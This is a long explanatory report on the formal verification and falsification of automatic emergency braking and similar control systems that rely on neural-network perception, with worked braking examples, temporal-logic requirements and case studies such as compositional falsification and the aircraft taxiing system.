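# Formal verification of automatic emergency braking and other control systems that rely on neural-network sensors

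## How a camera, a neural network and a brake controller form a loop

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is defined in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), as a set of sensors and sub-systems that detect an imminent crash, brake if the driver has not done so, and add force if the driver has braked too gently. In 2024 NHTSA adopted a standard that will make AEB compulsory on new light vehicles, and it expects the standard to save at least 362 lives a year. Engineers also write "advanced" or "autonomous" emergency braking, and *Intelligent Momentary Assisted Control for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (2021) treats the three names as interchangeable.

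Almost all light vehicles in the United States now have AEB as standard equipment, according to NHTSA's press release *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* (24 November 2026). The agency proposed moving the main compliance date from September 2029 to September 2031 because preliminary tests of 2025 models showed that current systems do not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. It also asked for data on cars that brake when nothing is there.

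AEB is a cyber-physical system, meaning software that controls physical machinery. Other examples are lane keeping, adaptive cruise control and a program that steers a taxiing aircraft along a runway. In all of them, a software error can make a heavy machine move wrongly. Many now contain a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from numerical weights fitted to examples rather than from hand-written rules. In AEB, the network usually turns a camera image into a label such as "obstacle" or "none", or into an estimate such as a distance. This report calls it the perception network.

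### Once round the loop

Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, write the system as four equations, where t counts time steps:

- x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t))
- y(t) = g(x(t), noise)
- z(t) = h(y(t))
- u(t) = c(z(t))

The state x contains the physical quantities that describe the situation, here the distance d to the obstacle and the speed v of the car. The function g represents the camera and the scene in front of it. It turns the state into an image y, with a second input, noise, to account for light, weather and other conditions that make images from the same spot differ. The perception network h turns the image into a label z, which is 1 for an obstacle and 0 for none. The controller c turns the label into a braking command u. The function f, which represents the physics of the car, turns the current state and the command into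 the next state, from which the camera produces the next image.

Cleaveland and colleagues use a very simple model of motion for f. In each step of length τ, the distance falls by τ × v and the speed falls by τ × b, where b is the deceleration that the controller has commanded. The controller's formula is also short. The two middle functions, g and h, are harder to handle. Nobody can write a formula for how a street looks in the rain, and although h is a formula, it is far too large for anyone to read. The main approaches to verifying these systems differ mostly in what they substitute for g and h.

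Engineers call this arrangement a closed loop because the controller's action changes what the camera records next, so errors feed back into later images. If the detector misses an obstacle, the car gets closer while still moving fast, which leaves less room to stop but also makes the obstacle larger in the image and easier to detect. In a synthetic test, Cleaveland and colleagues simulated a detector whose chance of detection varies smoothly with distance; their formula gives about 18% at 50 m and 62% at 30 m. An earlier paper from the same group, *Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis* (Cleaveland, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2021), notes, however, that successive detections are correlated because the weather and the car's position hardly change from one image to the next.

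### The braking rule

The fourth equation simplifies matters, because a braking rule needs more than a yes or no. In the 2021 paper the controller receives the distance along with each detection, and it also uses the speed. Both papers take their rule from a 2011 design for commercial vehicles. It rests on three quantities:

- time to collision: TTC = d / v
- braking-critical distance: d_br = v × T_s + k × v² / (2 × a_max)
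- warning index: WI = (d − d_br) / (v × T_h)

Time to collision is how long the car would take to reach the obstacle at its present speed. It is the most widely used trigger for AEB, and *Development and Simulation-based Testing of a 5G-Connected Intersection AEB System* (2021) gives 2 seconds as the usual threshold. Used alone, a 2-second threshold triggers braking too late at high speeds, because the distance the car needs to stop grows with the square of its speed, while the distance it covers in 2 seconds grows only in proportion to its speed. For a car that can brake at 8 m/s², this happens above 32 m/s (115 km/h).

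The braking-critical distance has two terms. The first is the distance the car covers during the system's own delay T_s, which is assumed to be negligible. The second is the stopping distance at the maximum deceleration a_max, with a friction factor k set to 1. The warning index is the distance to the obstacle minus the braking-critical distance, divided by the distance the car covers in a driver's average reaction time T_h, set to 2 seconds. At an index of 1, a driver who reacts after 2 seconds and then brakes at full force stops just at the obstacle. At 0, only immediate full braking prevents a collision, and below 0 even that is not enough.

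The controller chooses how hard to brake by comparing the warning index with a fixed threshold, C1, and the time to collision with another, C2. The car does not brake if both quantities are above their thresholds, brakes lightly if only one is, and brakes fully if neither is. The following table applies these rules to a car travelling at a steady 20 m/s with a maximum deceleration of 8 m/s², which makes d_br 25 m. The thresholds, C1 = 0.5 and C2 = 2 s, are illustrative.

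| Distance | Time to collision | Warning index | Action on detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 2.5 s | 0.625 | none |
| 44 m | 2.2 s | 0.475 | light braking |
| 40 m | 2.0 s | 0.375 | full braking |
| 30 m | 1.5 s | 0.125 | full braking |

If the network detects no obstacle in an image, the rule commands no braking, however close an obstacle may be. If this happens during an emergency stop, the brakes release until the network detects an obstacle again.

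### Networks that sense and networks that brake

In the system just described, the network is used only for sensing, and a rule a few lines long controls the brakes. Other researchers use a network to control the brakes too. In *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control*, Tran, Cai and colleagues (2019) studied a network that receives the exact distance and speed and outputs a braking force. They trained it in the driving simulator CARLA by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward. Their equations don't include a camera, so the network they had to analyse had only two inputs.

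*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) puts a perception network and a control network in one loop. Twenty times a second, the first uses a 32-by-32-pixel image to estimate the distance, and the second turns this estimate and the true speed into a braking command. The benchmark comes from *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024), which treats the whole path from image to braking force as a single controller.

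The design determines what counts as an error. If a network outputs a distance, its error is a number of metres rather than a simple right or wrong. The three perception networks that Akinwande and colleagues compared had average errors between 0.17 and 0.38 m on simulated images held out of training. An average can be this small even if the network overestimates the distance by 30 m on a rare image, and an error that large affects the brakes in much the same way as no detection.

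### Misses, false alarms and the confusion matrix

For a network that outputs labels there are two kinds of error. A miss, or false negative, is an image that contains an obstacle which the network does not report. A false alarm, or false positive, is a report of an obstacle that is not there. Researchers count both on a test set, a collection of images whose true labels they know, and arrange the results in a confusion matrix. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, define each entry as the share of images of one true class to which the network gives a particular label, so every column adds up to 1. Suppose a test set has 1,000 images with an obstacle and 4,000 without:

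| | Obstacle present (1,000 images) | No obstacle (4,000 images) |
|---|---|---|
| Network reports an obstacle | 900 (0.90) | 40 (0.01, false alarms) |
| Network reports none | 100 (0.10, misses) | 3,960 (0.99) |

Such a table gives several summary figures that are easy to confuse. The error rate is the number of errors of both kinds divided by the number of images, here 140 out of 5,000, or 2.8%. It is a poor measure of safety. If only one image in a hundred contained an obstacle, a network that always answered "none" would have an error rate of 1% and would never trigger the brakes. Recall is the share of real obstacles that the network reports, here 0.90. Precision is the share of reports that are true, here 900 out of 940, or 0.96, and it changes with the mix of images even if the network does not. Badithela and colleagues compute precision from recall and the false-alarm rate, as 0.90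 / (0.90 + 0.01), which gives 0.99 because it weights both classes equally.

The matrix also doesn't show where an error happens. In *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) modelled a car that uses radar for obstacles within 30 m and a camera only beyond that. They found that one well-known network got an image corresponding to a distance of 4.88 m wrong, but the error did not affect the car because it does not use the camera at that distance.

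### A car at 20 m/s, 50 m from an obstacle

The example used from here on is a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle 50 m ahead. It can brake at 8 m/s², its camera takes 10 images a second, and it must stay at least 5 m from the obstacle. The starting distance, speed and 5 m limit come from Cleaveland and colleagues. The braking rule is simpler than theirs because it has no thresholds. The first detection triggers full braking until the car stops. Dreossi and colleagues used this rule, called latched braking, in another simulated car, whose network was meant to detect cows on the road.

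The car needs 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 m to stop, and it travels 2 m between images. If image 0 is taken at 50 m and the network first detects the obstacle in image k, the car starts to brake at 50 − 2k metres and stops 25 − 2k metres from the obstacle. This leaves the required 5 m if k is at most 10, so braking may start at any of the eleven images from 0 to 10.

| First detection | Distance at that moment | Outcome |
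|---|---|---|
| image 0 | 50 m | stops 25 m away |
| image 1 | 48 m | stops 23 m away |
| image 5 | 40 m | stops 15 m away |
| image 10 | 30 m | stops 5 m away |
| image 11 | 28 m | stops 3 m away, too close |
| image 13 | 24 m | hits the obstacle at 4 m/s |

A single miss thus costs at most 2 m out of 20, and under latched braking a miss after the first detection costs nothing. To break the 5 m limit the network has to miss the obstacle in all eleven images in a row. For actual contact it takes thirteen. (The research literature usually calls any breach of the limit a collision.)

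This margin shrinks quickly if the car is faster or the obstacle comes into view later. At 25 m/s the car needs 39 m to stop, and only three images arrive early enough for braking to start in time. At the original speed, if a parked van hides the obstacle until the car is 30 m away, there is only one such image, and the car can't stop in time if the network misses the obstacle in it.

Without the latch, every miss during braking releases the brakes for a tenth of a second. The stopping distance grows by the distance the car travels in that time, which is 2 m at 20 m/s but only 0.5 m at 5 m/s. If the network detects the obstacle in image 0 and then misses it in every second image, the latched car stops 25 m from the obstacle, while the unlatched car needs 49 m to stop and ends up 1 m from it.

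With the latch, a single false alarm stops the car, even on an empty road. At a false-alarm rate of 1% and 10 images a second, that would happen after about ten seconds of driving. Without the latch, the same false alarm would slow the car by 0.8 m/s. In the 2021 paper, Cleaveland and colleagues put a filter between the network and the controller that passes on a detection only if the network made one in at least two of the last three images. The filter removes isolated false alarms and isolated misses, but it delays the start of braking by at least one image.

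### Proof and test

A test runs the system in one case and records what happens. It can reveal a failure, but a thousand successful runs don't prove that the next one will succeed. Formal verification is the attempt to prove, by mathematics or exhaustive computation, that a model of the system meets a precise requirement in every case the model contains. The requirement is usually written in temporal logic, a formal language for requirements over time.

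In the running example, each of images 0 to 10 can produce a detection or a miss, which makes 2,048 possible sequences. Fifty simulations could all end in safe stops, but the inequality 25 − 2k ≥ 5 covers every sequence and shows that only the one with eleven misses is unsafe. With real images, trying every input is impossible. Dreossi and colleagues put the number of possible colour images of 1,000 by 600 pixels at 256 to the power of 1,800,000.

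In one simulated run of Tran and colleagues' learned controller, the car started 97.3 m from the obstacle at 25.55 m/s and stopped 1.88 m short of it. They also proved that, for every starting distance from 97 to 97.5 m and every starting speed from 25.2 to 25.5 m/s, over 60 time steps (4 seconds) the car always has enough time left to stop under full braking.

The proof covers only what the model includes. The step-by-step motion formula holds the speed constant within each tenth of a second, so it gives a stopping distance of 26 m for the running example instead of 25 m, which is an error on the safe side. Ignoring a wet road is an unsafe error. If the car can brake at only 5 m/s², it needs 40 m to stop and has to start braking by image 2 instead of image 10. An engineer can measure the deceleration on a wet track and correct the model, but the camera is harder to model accurately. Akinwande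 and colleagues say that their guarantees hold for the stand-in they used for the camera, and that no formal result links it to a real one.

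## What can be stated and checked about such a system

The obvious requirement for a perception network, that it labels every image correctly, can't currently be written as a formal specification. For a pedestrian detector h, the requirement would be that for every image y, h(y) = 1 exactly when y contains a pedestrian. A computer can evaluate h(y), but nobody has a formula over pixel values that is true of every image containing a pedestrian and false of every other image.

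### Why correct perception has no formula

Definitions of a pedestrian tend to rely on other terms that are also hard to define. An engineer could define one as a figure with a head, a torso, arms and legs, but would then need formulas that identify those parts from pixels. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) calls this the grounding problem. Everyday definitions are also inexact. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) starts from a dictionary definition, "a person going on foot", and suggests that "person" may be closer to what the engineers mean. A car should also brake for someone in a wheelchair, for example. The paper concludes that the training images must count as part of the specification. However, a finite set of labelled images specifies the correct answer only for those images.

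Another reason not to expect a formula is that, as *CAMUS* (2019) points out, anyone who could extract the number and positions of pedestrians from an image without error would already have solved the problem of safe driving. *CAMUS* proposes including a simulator in the proof. The simulator generates each image from settings, such as where a pedestrian stands, so the settings determine whether the image contains a pedestrian. This makes the requirement precise, but only for pedestrians as that simulator draws them.

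In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019), Cheng, Huang and colleagues studied an Audi network that reads a camera image and suggests where to steer. They wanted to prove that it never suggests far left when the road bends right. They could not write "the road bends right" as a constraint on pixels, so they trained a second network to recognise such images from values inside the first. They proved the property on the assumption that the second network recognises bends perfectly and that the internal values stay within the range seen in training. They could not prove that the Audi network never suggests going straight on when the road bends right. When they tried to recognise traffic in adjacent lanes in the same way, the second network did little better than chance.

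Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) argued in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* that a formal specification of the network may be unnecessary, and that engineers should specify the behaviour of the whole system instead. A minimum distance is easy to specify because distance is a physical quantity, and the formula need not mention images or networks. Most research on emergency braking follows this advice.

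### Two languages for requirements over time

Temporal logic extends ordinary logic with operators for time. Linear temporal logic (LTL) treats a run of the system as a sequence of steps, and its building blocks are statements that are true or false at each step, such as "the car is stationary". Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, list four main operators:

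- G p, or □p: p is true at every step ("always")
- F p, or ◇p: p is true at some step ("eventually")
- X p: p is true at the next step
- p U q: q becomes true at some step, and p is true until then

Engineers can nest the temporal operators G ("always") and F ("eventually"). For example, G(z = 1 ⇒ F(v = 0)) means that whenever the network reports an obstacle (z = 1), the car eventually stops (v = 0).

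This formula sets no deadline for "later". Signal temporal logic (STL) formulas can include deadlines and thresholds on continuously changing quantities. For instance, F[0,3](v < 0.5) means that the speed falls below 0.5 m/s within 3 seconds. According to Tumova and colleagues, an algorithm can generally determine whether a system meets an LTL formula, but no algorithm can do so for STL in general.

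STL can also grade a single run. Its robustness value, ρ, measures how far the run is from violating the formula, or how badly it has violated it:

- ρ(d > 5) = d − 5
- ρ(not p) = −ρ(p)
- ρ(p and q) = the smaller of ρ(p) and ρ(q)
- ρ(G p) = the smallest value of ρ(p) over time
- ρ(F p) = the largest value of ρ(p) over time

The next table shows these rules applied to three runs of the example with latched braking. Each column gives the distance to the obstacle at one-second intervals.

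| Time | First detection in image 5 | First detection in image 10 | First detection in image 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 50 m | 50 m | 50 m |
| 1 s | 31 m | 30 m | 30 m |
| 2 s | 19 m | 14 m | 13.2 m |
| 3 s | 15 m | 6 m | 4.4 m |
| 4 s | 15 m | 5 m | 3 m |
| Robustness of G(d > 5) | 10 | 0 | −2 |

*Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) explains that a run satisfies the formula if the value is positive and violates it if the value is negative, while a value of zero is inconclusive. For example, the middle run violates "more than 5 m" but satisfies "at least 5 m", even though both requirements have the same robustness, d − 5, which is zero for this run.

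For F[0,3](v < 0.5), the car that detects the obstacle in image 5 scores 0.5, because it is stationary after 3 seconds. The car that detects it in image 11 is still moving at 4.8 m/s at that point and scores −4.3. If an engineer joins the two requirements with "and", the first car's score is the smaller of 10 and 0.5. That compares metres with metres per second, so the result depends on the choice of units. The sign is still reliable, and the size can still guide falsification, an automated search for a failing run, towards runs with lower scores.

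### Five kinds of requirement

| Kind | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant | G(d > 5) | the car is always more than 5 m from the obstacle |
| Bound on time to collision | G(d > 1.5 × v) | the time to collision is always above 1.5 s |
| Reach-avoid | F(v = 0) and G(d > 0) | the car stops, and never touches the obstacle |
| No needless stop | G(no pedestrian ⇒ v > 0) | the car does not stop when nobody is there |
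| Probability threshold | P ≥ 0.999 [G(d > 5)] | the car keeps its distance with a probability of at least 99.9% |

Cleaveland and colleagues check the invariant, which requires the car to keep a minimum distance at all times. Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, require this only while the car is moving, written G(moving ⇒ distance > Δ), where Δ is the minimum distance. This avoids counting it as a violation when a pedestrian walks up to a stopped car, which breaks the plain invariant through no fault of the car.

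The table lists the bound on time to collision as d > 1.5 × v instead of d / v > 1.5 to avoid dividing by zero when the car stops. A car can meet either this bound or the invariant while breaking the other. The car that first detects the obstacle in image 10 stops 5 m away, but its time to collision falls to 1.12 seconds while it brakes, which breaks the bound. A car moving at 1 m/s, 2 m from the obstacle, meets the bound but breaks the invariant.

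A reach-avoid requirement combines something the system must do with something it must not do. For braking, the car must stop and must not hit the obstacle. Without the "reach" half, a car with broken brakes that approaches from 50 m at 1 m/s would pass a 12-second test, because it wouldn't get to the obstacle in time. Akinwande and colleagues use this form, and *Closing the Loop* (2026), by the same three researchers, likewise requires the car to stop before the distance reaches zero. In their braking benchmark, however, only the "avoid" half can fail, because the modelled car slows by 2.53 m/s² even without a braking command. Even from the highest starting speed, 30 m/s, it stops within the 11.9 seconds that the model covers.

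A car that stops at once and stays there would satisfy all the requirements so far. Badithela and colleagues therefore give their simulated car three requirements. If a pedestrian is on the pavement ahead, the car must stop just before that point. If some other object or nothing is there, the car must not stop there. It must never stop earlier. These requirements cover only complete stops, so a false alarm that only slows the car breaks none of them, although needless braking is also undesirable.

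The first four requirements apply to every run, which is often too strict. A model that allows a miss in any image also allows eleven in a row, and the running example then fails the invariant, however rare such a sequence is. A probability threshold takes this rarity into account. Badithela and colleagues define the probability for a given starting state and true situation, such as a car 50 m from a pedestrian. To turn it into a risk per kilometre, an engineer would also need to know how often such situations arise.

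### What each answer means

A counterexample is a starting state and a sequence of inputs that produce a run violating the formula. In the running example, the inputs would be eleven missed images in a row. A counterexample proves that the model does not always meet the requirement, and an engineer can replay it to look for the cause. It does not show how often such a run would occur.

A proof covers a set of starting states. Akinwande and colleagues divide starting distances from 0 to 60 m and speeds from 0 to 30 m/s into 10,000 cells, each 0.6 m by 0.3 m/s. They mark a cell "verified" if the car stops in time from every state in it, whatever images their stand-in for the camera produces. They mark it "falsified" if they find one failing run, even if other starts in the cell are safe. With a stand-in that produces greyscale images, they verified 6,536 cells and falsified 3,464.

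Most of the second number is unrelated to perception. The modelled car can brake at no more than 7.93 m/s², so from nearly a third of the starting states it would collide even if it braked fully at once. One such state is a speed of 30 m/s at 10 m from the obstacle.

A cell is "unresolved" if the search finds no failing run and the proof does not succeed. Proof methods usually compute a set somewhat larger than the set of states the car can reach, so the computed set can touch the obstacle even when the car cannot reach it. The earlier method of Cai, Fan and Bak left 3,868 cells of this benchmark unresolved. Akinwande and colleagues resolved them and found that all but one were safe. On a version with colour images, 1,825 cells are still unresolved, 1,822 of them because the researchers have not analysed them yet.

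A model with fixed probabilities gives a single probability of safety, which is only as accurate as the error rates used to compute it. If the model leaves some choices open or specifies its probabilities only as ranges, the result is an interval. Cleaveland and colleagues compute the lowest and highest probability of safety that any combination of these choices and ranges allows. If the interval runs from 0.97 to 0.995, the system meets a threshold of 0.95 and fails one of 0.999, but whether it meets a threshold of 0.99 is unknown until more data or a finer model narrows the interval.

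### Requirements on perception alone

Some properties of a network are easy to state without defining a pedestrian. The most studied is local robustness, which means that small changes to an image do not change its label. For an image x and a distance δ, it requires that h(x′) = h(x) for every image x′ closer to x than δ. Grese and Pasareanu note in *Verification of the learned model* that such a guarantee holds only for small regions around individual images. If it held around every possible image, the network would have to give a picture of a pedestrian and a picture of an empty road the same label, because a long enough series of tiny changes turns one into the other.

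Cheng and colleagues observe that researchers largely fall back on properties like this one because they cannot describe the relevant sets of images. But a network can be locally robust at an image it labels wrongly. For example, a network that always outputs "none" is locally robust at every image. Or suppose a network fails to detect a pedestrian in dark clothing in all eleven images from 50 m to 30 m, and no small change to any of these images alters its output. The network is locally robust at all of them, but the car stops too close or hits the pedestrian.

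Other requirements concern whole sequences of detections. Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, developed spatio-temporal perception logic to express them. STL tracks a fixed list of quantities, such as distance and speed, while the new logic can refer to each detected object, its class and the box around it in the image. One of their requirements is that the network assigns every newly detected object a class within 1 second and keeps that class until the object disappears. Another is that the boxes around a car overlap from one image to the next. They cite the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which the sensors of an Uber test car detected a pedestrian but the software failed to settle on one class and so could not predict the pedestrian's path. In a public set of driving images, they show a network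 reclassifying a cyclist as a pedestrian in the third image. Checking arbitrary formulas in this logic can take a lot of computation, so they also identify a subset that a computer can check efficiently.

Both requirements compare the network's output only with itself. This is useful because, as *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) points out, a car on the road has no ground truth to check the output against. But a network can also pass by being consistently wrong or by never detecting the object. A correct network can pass and still be too slow. If a car at 25 m/s detects a pedestrian 50 m ahead, takes the permitted second to assign the right class and only then brakes at 8 m/s², it hits the pedestrian at 15 m/s.

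High accuracy does not guarantee that the car will avoid a collision either. *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* (2018) describes two networks retrained on images that an earlier version had misclassified. Both reached about 92% accuracy on validation images, yet in a simulated braking system neither prevented a collision in the hardest configurations, although the car braked earlier than before and hit the obstacle at a lower speed.

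In the running example, a safe stop is guaranteed if the network's output satisfies F[0,1](z = 1), meaning at least one detection within the first second. This requirement follows from the braking distance and the latch, and changes with them. At 25 m/s, the deadline for detection is 0.2 seconds. Seshia, Desai and colleagues have derived constraints on a network's inputs from requirements on the whole car, but they regard these constraints as a guide for finding failures, not as a specification of the network.

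## The case for searching for misclassifications that cause a crash

In falsification, engineers run the network that will go into the car together with the braking controller and a simulator that generates the camera's images, and search for a run that violates the requirement. They don't need a formula for the camera, a simplified version of the network or access to a supplier's source code. If the search succeeds, they get a starting state and a scene that they can use to replay the failure, find its cause and retrain the network.

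The main difficulty is the number of possible images. Engineers could test the network on its own, which is much faster than simulating whole drives, but many of the errors they found would not affect the car.

### Harmful and harmless errors

*The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety arguments for perception components, classifies errors as hazardous or benign depending on their context. Failing to detect a vehicle may be hazardous when it is close ahead but benign when it is far away. The paper also defines patterns of errors over a whole drive, because the danger may come from a series of errors rather than from any single image, as with the eleven misses in a row in the running example.

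The size of an error is a poor guide to the harm it does. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) studied a Volkswagen whose camera network steers rather than brakes. They added effects such as rain and blur to recorded images and measured how much the steering commands changed. Then they drove the car along a street at 20 km/h with the same effects applied to the live images. On the recordings, artificial raindrops caused eight times the mean squared error of a filter that keeps only sharp detail. On the street, the car completed the route with the heaviest raindrops but collided 96% of the way along it with the strongest filter.

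One response is to count errors by their effect on braking. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) does this on 155 simulated routes, recording a miss only if the car had to brake and never did during the episode.

### A perfect network and one that is always wrong

Dreossi and colleagues, who first published their method in 2017, look for harmful errors without simulating every error the network makes. They call the method compositional falsification because it analyses the car and the network separately and then combines the results:

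1. Replace the network with a perfect classifier and find the starting states from which the car meets the requirement.
2. Replace it with a classifier that is always wrong and find these states again.
3. Take the states that are safe with the perfect classifier but unsafe with the wrong one. These form the region of uncertainty. Search there for images that the real network misclassifies.
4. Put the real network back and simulate the whole system from those states with those images.

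U⁺ is the set of starts that are safe with the perfect classifier, and U⁻ is the set that are safe with the wrong one. The region of uncertainty, U⁺ \ U⁻, contains the starts that are in U⁺ but not in U⁻. The first two steps involve no images, so the search covers only the starting speed and distance. A tool called Breach estimates the two sets by simulating a sample of starts.

The car in the running example might also have a radar that detects any obstacle within 30 m. It would then brake at once if the camera network were perfect, or when it is 30 m from the obstacle if the network never reported it.

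| Start | Perfect network | Always-wrong network | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s, 50 m | stops 25 m away | stops 5 m away | safe either way |
| 25 m/s, 50 m | stops 11 m away | hits the obstacle at 12 m/s | region of uncertainty |
| 25 m/s, 40 m | stops 1 m away, too close | hits the obstacle at 12 m/s | unsafe either way |

Only the second start requires studying images. The third is also a failure that the method reports, but a better network would not prevent it. Without the radar, the car with the always-wrong network would never brake, and the first start would also fall into the region of uncertainty. The method therefore saves the most work on cars with a second sensor.

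### Searching a cube of images

The region of uncertainty still contains far too many images to try them all. Dreossi and colleagues therefore vary a few features of a realistic scene instead of individual pixels. They start with pictures of a car on a two-lane desert road and change its sideways position, its distance and the brightness of the picture. Each feature runs from 0 to 1, so every picture corresponds to a point in a cube. At (0, 0, 0) the car is on the left, close and dimly lit, and at (1, 1, 1) it is on the right, far away and brightly lit. The distance coordinate links the cube to the region of uncertainty. For example, a starting distance of 40 m corresponds to a coordinate of 0.2.

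Points chosen at random tend to cluster and leave gaps, where a small group of errors could go unnoticed. The search uses two kinds of sequence that spread points more evenly. A Halton sequence is made by writing the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on in a prime base, reversing the digits of each, and putting them after "0." to form a fraction. In base 2 this gives 1/2, 1/4, 3/4 and 1/8, so later points fall into the gaps between earlier ones. Each further dimension uses a different prime. In a lattice sequence of m points, the first coordinate of point i is i/m, and each of the others is the fractional part of i times an irrational number. With √2, for instance, the values begin 0.414, 0.828, 0.243.

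The network labels the picture at each point, and the program interpolates between the labels to map where the network is likely to be wrong. It then checks the map against the network at new points and adds samples until the two disagree rarely enough. This process has not been proven to end, though in the researchers' experience it always did. The map is only a guide to where to look. With 1,000 lattice points, it disagreed with one network on 9% of 300 new pictures and with another on 17%. A collision counts as a counterexample only if it also happens in a simulation of the full system.

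### What the search found

The two networks were AlexNet and Inception-v3, general image classifiers that are long out of date, so the results are better evidence about the method than about current cars. AlexNet usually recognised a car in either lane but often missed one in the middle of the road. The researchers suggest that its training set may have contained too few pictures of cars in that position.

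They connected AlexNet to a simulated car with a 30 m radar. The car started at up to 40 mph, with a stationary car up to 60 m ahead. The requirement was that the distance between the cars stay above zero, so the robustness value is the smallest distance, in metres, during the run. A negative value means that the car kept moving past the point of impact in the simulation.

| Starting speed | Starting distance | Picture | Robustness |
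|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 40 m | misclassified | −24.60 |
| 27 mph | 45 m | misclassified | −23.86 |
| 27 mph | 45 m | other car moved to the right | 9.09 |
| 31 mph | 56 m | misclassified | −24.38 |
| 31 mph | 56 m | other car moved to the left | 12.41 |
| 24 mph | 35 m | misclassified | 7.40 |
| 25 mph | 45 m | misclassified | 7.67 |
| 28 mph | 50 m | misclassified | 9.93 |

Three of the six misclassified pictures led to a collision, and it would have been hard to guess which three. At 25 mph, for example, an error led to a crash from 40 m but not from 45 m. In both cases the researchers tried, moving the other car sideways to a place where the map predicted a correct label prevented the collision, which is good evidence that the wrong labels had caused the collisions.

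The simulated controller was probably a weak part as well as the network, however. A car at 25 mph (11 m/s) can stop within 30 m by braking at 2.1 m/s², so in the first run in the table the controller must have braked too late or too weakly after the radar took over. An engineer could repair that fault without changing the network.

Inception-v3 made fewer errors, but the lattice sequence found an isolated one among correct answers, the error at 4.88 m mentioned earlier. It was harmless because from that distance the car crashed at every starting speed from 4 to 40 mph, even with a perfect classifier.

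The second case study used a driving simulator from the online school Udacity and a small network trained to recognise cows. The network had reached 95% accuracy on only about 200 validation images. The researchers skipped the comparison of perfect and always-wrong classifiers and searched the images directly, varying the cow's sideways position by up to 4 m, its rotation and the strength of the red in the picture. They found a cluster of misclassified pictures and an isolated one. In most simulations run with these pictures, the car hit the cow. The accuracy figure did not reveal this problem because it is an average, and the errors were concentrated in particular poses and colours.

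### From a failure to a repair

Seshia's group at Berkeley turned this line of work into a general toolkit, VerifAI (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, *VERIFAI*, 2019). Engineers define a scene in a programming language called Scenic, giving ranges for details such as positions and colours. VerifAI picks values from these ranges, runs a simulator and computes the robustness of each run. Some of its search methods, such as Halton sequences, ignore the results of earlier runs, while others use them to look for values that give lower robustness. VerifAI stores the failures in an error table, with one row per failure and one column per feature of the scene, so that engineers can look for what the failures have in common.

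In one test, a simulated car had to steer around traffic cones and a broken-down vehicle. The search found that the network failed to detect the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange. The car changed lane too late and crashed. Small changes to individual pixels can also fool a network, but a driver might actually meet an orange car behind orange cones.

*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) gives the most complete demonstration. It tested an experimental Boeing system that uses a camera to keep a taxiing aircraft on the runway centreline. The simulations varied the aircraft's starting position and heading, the clouds, the rain and the time of day. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 m of the centreline in 10 seconds and stay there. It did so in only 55% of over 4,000 runs, and it left the runway in 9.1%.

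The error table showed failures in the early morning, at a junction with another runway and, surprisingly, on clear afternoons. The researchers suspected the aircraft's own shadow, which appeared in the image shortly after noon. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared. They also replaced the network's estimates with the true position and heading in the failed runs. The aircraft then met the requirement every time, which showed that the network, not the steering controller, had caused the failures.

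Next they retrained the network on the same number of images, this time spread evenly over the conditions they had tested. The share of runs that left the runway fell from 9.1% to 0.6%, and the share that met the requirement rose to 83%. The junction still caused failures, so they prepared another training set with more images from that stretch. The new training images and the test runs came from the same simulator and the same range of conditions, so the figures may overstate the gain on a real runway.

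A failure in a simulator is useful only if it can also happen outside one. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues used VerifAI to simulate 1,294 versions of a scene in which a car turns right while a pedestrian hesitates in the road. About 2% were unsafe. The researchers repeated two of the unsafe versions on a test track with a real car and a dummy. Five of these eight track runs were unsafe, and in one of them the car hit the dummy after failing to detect it for at least a second. Versions that had been safe in simulation were safe in 14 of 15 track runs. The car detected obstacles with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, so the experiment did not test simulated camera images. The track tests took eight people half a day to set up and another half-day to complete about 25 runs, which is a strong reason to use a simulator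 to choose the cases.

### Newer searches and more realistic images

Later researchers have kept the idea of searching only where an error could matter. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) presents Foresee, a tool that forecasts risky moments in a simulated drive and concentrates its tests around them. On a driving system called InterFuser, it found 73 collisions in 4.7 hours, or 15.5 an hour. An exhaustive search found 271 in 64 hours, or 4.2 an hour. Foresee thus found collisions faster but left many undiscovered. Dreossi and colleagues have a firmer reason than a forecast of low risk for excluding starts from their region of uncertainty, because the perfect and always-wrong networks lead to the same verdict from those starts.

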